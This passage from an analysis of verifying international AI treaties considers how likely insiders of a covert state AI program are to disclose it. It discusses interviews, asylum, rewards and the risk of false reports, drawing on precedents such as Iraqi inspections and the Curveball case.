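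The verifier won't know d either. If it gives equal weight to disclosure chances of 78, 39 and 14 percent, five silent years lower the probability that a program exists from 20 to about 12 percent, and another five lower it only to about 9 percent. The second period is less informative because the first has already made the kind of program most likely to leak improbable. After five years, if there is a program, the chance that it is the most tightly controlled kind has risen from a third to about a half.

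Early silence also deserves less weight because a program may start small. In his 2021 paper, Grimes lets the number of conspirators grow over time, and a covert program would probably grow too. One that grows steadily from 100 insiders to 500 over five years accumulates 1,500 person-years, the same as one with a constant 300. At the assumed rate, however, the growing program has a 30 percent chance of disclosure in its first two years, while the constant one has a 45 percent chance.

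These figures apply only if every disclosure reaches the verifier, and an intelligence service that receives one may keep it secret. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies, so an international verifier could depend heavily on what governments choose to share. If half of all disclosures never arrive, the 78 percent in the first row falls to 53 percent, and silence lowers the probability of a program to 11 percent instead of 5.

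What silence means also depends on whether the state expects its staff to talk. A government that expects disclosure may decide not to cheat, while one that trusts its staff may go ahead. The secret programs that exist will then be mostly those with a low chance of disclosure, and a verifier who assumes an average disclosure rate will be too reassured by silence. Whistleblower programs may do most of their good by deterring governments that can't control their staff, and the verifier would never see a disclosure from those governments.

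Careless leaks also help the verifier somewhat. The FBI checked every one of the atomic bomb project's nearly 129,000 workers, according to AI Frontiers, yet the official history described by the Federation of American Scientists counted more than 1,500 leaks. If all those workers had served for three years, that would be about 3,900 leaks per million person-years, many times the rate of deliberate disclosure. The comparison is loose because some leaks came from outsiders. Most leaks also did no known harm to the project, and a stray remark helps a verifier only if someone recognises what it means.

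### Private meetings with staff

A verifier can try to raise the disclosure rate among the people the state has selected. If selection and fear have cut the chance of disclosure from 78 percent to 14 percent, doubling the rate raises that chance to 26 percent. Restoring it to 78 percent would take a tenfold increase in the rate.

Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective, but Baker and colleagues are less sure. They may disagree partly because Scher and Thiergart are considering a wide range of claims, including claims about known models and chip factories, where the staff are easier to find.

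The most developed proposal is regular private contact between employees and the verifier. Baker and colleagues explain that an anonymous website is not enough, because encryption and tools such as Tor, which hides internet users' locations, do not protect someone whose computer the state has compromised or whose desk is under a camera. They suggest that the verifier physically secure a building near the workplace. The state would have to send relevant employees there periodically, and every visit would last the same length of time so that someone who reported a violation would not stand out.

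Inside, an employee could look at his employer's declarations on a supervised computer and say whether they matched what he knew. Representatives of both sides would be present but unable to see the screen. He would be allowed to pass on only a little information, which protects trade secrets and may make the arrangement acceptable to the state.

This would work best for people the state admits to employing. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier try to expose a false staff list by checking whether the number of staff is normal for the work and whether each visitor knows what someone in his job should know. Each impostor the state sends is another person who could reveal the deception. But sending everyone is impractical at the largest suppliers, such as the chipmaker TSMC and the cloud company AWS, which each employ around 100,000 people.

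In some specialties, a verifier might be able to meet nearly everyone. A state that wanted to defeat monitoring devices built into chips would probably need experts in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe had at least 200 serious ones. A verifier could meet most of the leading ones, and the state might find it hard to build a capable team entirely from people unknown in the field.

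Vetting would make disclosure less likely at all of these meetings. A state that chose its staff for loyalty could also rehearse them beforehand, question them afterwards and remind them that their families were at home.

### Interviews and the Iraqi precedent

In an interview, unlike in whistleblowing, an employee may reveal something without meaning to. Two colleagues who have agreed on a false story might contradict each other about who attended a meeting or how long a project ran. Scher notes that the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. He suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That safeguard would make an honest answer more dangerous for a researcher who wanted to report that country.

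Scher also proposes that declared organisations regularly submit statements that no forbidden research is under way, each signed by five or more employees from different divisions. If there were such research, each signature would require another person to lie or be unaware of it. Those running a well-compartmented program would choose employees who were unaware, so the verifier would do better to choose who signs.

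Iraq is the closest precedent for interviews under pressure. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqis in private, inside or outside Iraq, and to help them travel abroad with their families. On 7 March 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, reported that they had asked 38 people for private interviews and that 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. The invasion began later that month, before any scientist had left Iraq for an interview.

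Iraq no longer had active programs to build weapons of mass destruction, and scientists who denied having any were largely telling the truth. Many officials in Washington nevertheless took Iraqi scientists' reluctance to talk as a sign that they were hiding weapons. The scientists may have feared the regime or being misquoted. Refusal to talk is therefore weak evidence of guilt in a country where people are afraid to talk about anything.

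### Asylum and rewards

An offer of asylum is much less effective if it covers only the insider. Scher suggests extending it to the insider's family, which addresses one of the strongest deterrents to disclosure. But getting them out is difficult if the country restricts relatives' travel. The verifier might have to request the family's release as part of an official interview, which would identify the insider before he had said anything.

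Paying whistleblowers has a large domestic precedent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects with their help. Scher reports that it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010, and Baker and colleagues report that it awarded about $600 million in 2023 alone. A covert AI program would produce no fine to share, so the treaty's members would have to fund a fixed reward in advance.

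Rewards would probably be least effective in the programs with the best vetting, because vetting there is most likely to have removed people who would speak for money. Asylum and private contact suit people who object to the program but fear the consequences of saying so.

### Suppliers, rejected candidates and former staff

A verifier could also look for sources among the program's suppliers, candidates who failed its vetting or turned down its offer, and former staff. It could appeal to all of them at once by advertising for information about unusual recruitment, unexplained building work or missing chips.

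Seeking out former staff has a good precedent. After the Second World War the Soviet Union put German specialists to work on its atomic project, and in the 1950s it let many of them go home. British and American intelligence officers questioned those who returned and learned about Soviet uranium enrichment. The Soviets had expected this and had kept many of the Germans away from secret work for a year or more before releasing them, so much of what they knew was old. Old information would still help a verifier who only needs to learn that a program exists and where it began.

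Suppliers and rejected candidates may know too little to recognise a covert program. Former staff know more, but they may still be under surveillance. Small programs also have fewer people in all three groups. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a smaller facility employs fewer people and has a lower public profile, so it leaves fewer traces.

Meeting any source may also become harder. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, suggests that security services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will meet their agents, much as researchers have tried to predict crime. But it argues that human sources will matter more, because AI could spread disinformation widely and make electronic communications less secure.

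### False reports

Measures that encourage disclosure also encourage fabrication. A well-known case is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He arrived in Germany in 1999, applied for asylum and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell used his account at the UN in February 2003. No such laboratories existed, and in 2011 al-Janabi admitted that he had made them up.

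Excessive suspicion also does harm, because insiders elsewhere who learn how a defector was treated have one more reason to stay quiet. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States in 1964, spent more than three years in CIA detention because some officers believed that Moscow had sent him to mislead them. The agency later accepted him as genuine.

Selection makes this problem worse because it reduces true reports but not false ones. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance over five years that someone makes a credible but false allegation, whether or not a program exists, and that the verifier again starts with a 20 percent probability that one does. If a real program had a 78 percent chance of producing a true disclosure, at least one allegation would raise the verifier's probability to about 67 percent. If vetting and fear had cut that chance to 14 percent, the same evidence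 would raise it to only 36 percent. Vetting therefore helps the state even when somebody does speak, because the verifier has more reason to doubt him.

Baker and colleagues propose paying rewards only for allegations that the verifier can confirm independently. That would discourage people who invent stories for money, but not those who want asylum or revenge, or a rival government that wants to trigger an inspection. The verifier also needs details it can check, such as a location, the date equipment arrived or the name of a colleague, which are more useful than a general claim that a program exists. Two sources who have never met are also more useful than one who has been paid.
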